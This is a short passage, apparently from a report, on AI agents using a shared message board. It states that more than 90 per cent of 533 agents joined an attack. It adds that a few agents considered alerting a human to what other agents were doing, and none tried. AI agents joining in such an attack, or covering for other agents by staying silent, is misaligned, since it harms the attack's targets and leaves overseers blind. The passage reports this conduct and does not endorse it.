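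Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. A search of all the agents' records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none tried.
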